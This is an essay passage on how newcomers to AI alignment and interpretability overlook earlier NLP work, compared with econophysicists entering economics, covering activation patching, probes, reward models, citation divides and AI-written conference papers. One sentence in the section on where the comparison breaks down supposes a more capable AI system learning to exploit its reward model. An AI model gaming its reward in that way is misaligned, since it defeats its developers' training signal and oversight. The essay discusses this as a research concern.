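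In activation patching, for example, a researcher replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity recorded on a different input, and checks whether the output changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability traced the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Reading lists for newcomers often started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so recruits had little chance of noticing that the technique was older.

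Researchers who miss earlier work can also repeat its mistakes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. NLP researchers had learned that badly designed probes could appear to find more information in random numbers than in a trained network, so they adopted better baselines and simpler probes. Later mechanistic interpretability work with probes and related tools has faced many of the same criticisms.

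According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Their work on induction heads supports this. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow again, so a model reading A B A B A predicts B. Earlier researchers had described components one at a time, while this work explained how pairs of them interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who worked in the older tradition, also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and bringing in money.

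The reply is a good defence of induction heads, but it doesn't justify leaving a known baseline out of a paper. The newcomers could have had the insight without the omissions.

### Forums, conferences and citations

Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know it existed. Forum posts are quicker to publish than formal papers and are open to public criticism at once. Some alignment researchers also opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Econophysicists never had that reason for staying in physics journals.

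Mechanistic researchers have since moved into machine learning conferences, though they still largely avoided the specialised NLP venues when Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote. The 97.1% figure from *Whose Safety?* fits this shift, but a sample of conference papers can't show how much work appears only on the forums.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias. They warned that the two communities depend on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But that share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of it reflects how co-authorship works in general. They also found that 51% of the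 authors they studied had work that matched keywords from both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field. This figure makes the divide look worse than it is, because a paper about a training algorithm may have no reason to discuss the relationship between safety and ethics. Neither this study nor Roytburg and Miller's, which counted co-authors rather than citations, compares migrants with a host field.

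Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, is closer to the studies of econophysics. A reward model scores an AI system's answers during training. Engineers often fit it to people's choices between two answers, using

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. NLP researchers had long built evaluation metrics, which also score text. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations in either literature went to the other. Gehrmann identified the two literatures by keywords, so the exact percentage is rough.

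Gehrmann then ran CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a test designed for reward models. For the hard examples, the table shows how often each system picked the translation that people had rated higher.

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
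| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

The researchers who designed the test had concluded, without trying any existing translation metric, that hard translations needed more sophisticated methods. CometKiwi, one such metric, did very well on translations out of English but badly on translations into it, so the earlier work would have been a useful baseline but would not have solved the problem.

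Some separation is normal even between established neighbouring fields. According to *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), researchers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision each cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers at random. A low rate of citation between fields is therefore weak evidence of a problem by itself, and a missing baseline or an old method under a new name is better evidence.

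### Where the comparison with econophysics breaks down

Alignment has no equivalent of the core theory that economists learn from similar textbooks. Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on a shared approach and then progress much faster, but he had nearly given up that hope by the time he wrote his post. Researchers still disagree about which problems matter. Outsiders are therefore less likely to meet the kind of exclusion that Whitley's account predicts, but they will also find fewer people who can say with authority that an idea has already failed.

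AI companies can also adopt a method without waiting for journals. Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback for games and robots, then applied it to text. It trains a system to give answers that a reward model scores highly. NLP researchers had separately used reinforcement learning to improve translations and summaries. InstructGPT, the 2022 paper in which OpenAI used human feedback to make a language model follow instructions, cited none of that earlier work on generating text, according to Gehrmann. The method still became standard, which is strong evidence that AI methods can be adopted even when their developers neglect the literature.

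As with price impact, the users had an outside check, because a company soon notices if its product gets better. That check works less well for safety, because a method can make today's system more helpful and still fail on a more capable one that has learned to exploit the reward model. Companies may also prefer convenient theories. Wentworth suggests that a company racing to build powerful AI will endorse whichever view of alignment lets it keep racing.

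The third difference is that experiments are quicker. Unlike a macroeconomist, a researcher with an open model can often test an idea in days and let critics repeat the test. Bad ideas should be rejected sooner than they were in econophysics, at least when they concern existing systems. Researchers can test claims about future AI only indirectly, as with Bak's claims about mass extinctions.

Speed also affects what researchers choose to measure. *Whose Safety?* found that 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. A recruit from sociology or economics could contribute to research on people and deployed systems in ways that another mathematician probably could not.

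### AI-written papers

Cheap simulation software once made good agent-based models hard to find among the bad ones. AI may cause the same problem in many more fields. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted new rules for 2027 because people can now use AI to write papers on important problems that they do not understand. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers worry about the number of papers, their quality, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. They expected perhaps 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800. STOC received 1,665, even with a limit of five per author.

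The organisers also cite ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes alignment research. Its submissions rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. AI is probably not the only cause, since machine learning was already growing fast, but every submission needs reviewers regardless. The introduction to the series that includes Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) says that AI has made papers much easier to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work.

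A newcomer no longer has to spend months learning a field before producing something that looks like a contribution to it, which probably makes the flood of weak work worse for alignment. Theoretical computer scientists mostly write proofs, which others can check line by line. But many alignment papers argue that a result on a small model matters for a much more capable one, and that can't be checked the same way.

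AI also makes some old mistakes easier to avoid. In 2000, a physicist would have needed luck to find a wealth model in a sociology journal. A language model can now search for the same mechanism under other names. STOC lets authors use AI, and reviewers may use it for tasks such as checking previous work. It also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper and how it relates to earlier research. An alignment fellowship could ask for a similar talk before funding a project, as an easy way to test whether the applicant knows the field.

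### Practices that might help, and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to search the literature with someone from the established field. A sociologist could have told the physicists about Angle's model of wealth, and an NLP researcher could have pointed to the first uses of activation patching. Alignment programmes already provide mentors, but a mentor who learned from reading lists that begin in 2021 may have the same gaps as the recruit. At least one adviser should therefore come from the older field. If 20 fellows each need ten hours of an experienced researcher's time, the advising would take five working weeks in total.

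A bridging co-author can go further by explaining the work in terms the host field understands, as Gabaix did for Stanley's group. All eight cases had such a person, so having one does not guarantee acceptance. A co-author can also tie good measurements to a theory that later runs into problems, as Gabaix's theory did.

Recruits could also begin with a question people in the host field already ask. Investors wanted to know what large orders cost, and they used the physicists' answer. An AI company wants to know whether its reward model can be fooled. The risk, which Wentworth fears, is that the questions a company already asks may be the easy ones. One compromise is to try a new theory on a familiar question, where failure would be obvious, before trying it on a harder one. Timaeus did something like this when it tested its theory's predictions before turning to the safety of advanced models.

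Econophysicists would have avoided many doubtful power laws by using economists' statistical tests. The equivalent in alignment is to compare a new method with the best older one and check that a probe finds nothing in a random network. These checks take time, and some exciting results will fail them.

The alignment field's own tests may not be strict enough, though. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study in which none of the alignment papers examined included independent verification. Funders could pay for replications of the results they rely on, as the Santa Fe Institute did when it supported the team that failed to reproduce Packard's experiment. This would leave less money for new ideas, and researchers rarely build careers on replication.

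### The risk of deferring too much

All of this advice could silence an outsider who is right. The finance economists who laughed at behavioural research in 1986 were insiders, and psychologists who deferred to them would have given up. Physicists who accepted that price impact was linear would have had no reason to measure metaorders so carefully. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a more careful version of Wentworth's case for separation, arguing that bringing two communities together may be undesirable if it dilutes independent lines of research.

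Rules against weak work can have the same effect. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. That will save them time, but it could exclude a newcomer who has a correct proof and an unfamiliar way of explaining it.

Recruits can reduce this risk by deferring only on some questions. An NLP researcher is a good authority on whether someone has already tried a method and what went wrong, but a much weaker one on whether the method will matter for AI systems ten times as capable. Kahneman and Tversky similarly accepted economists' standards of evidence but rejected their assumptions about how people make decisions.

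That route is available only if a test exists. Funders of work on AI systems that do not exist yet will sometimes have to choose between an established view and a well-informed outsider's view without an experiment to settle the matter. They could reserve some grants for people who can explain the existing work accurately and still think it is mistaken. Most of those people will probably be wrong, and some of the grants will produce nothing useful.
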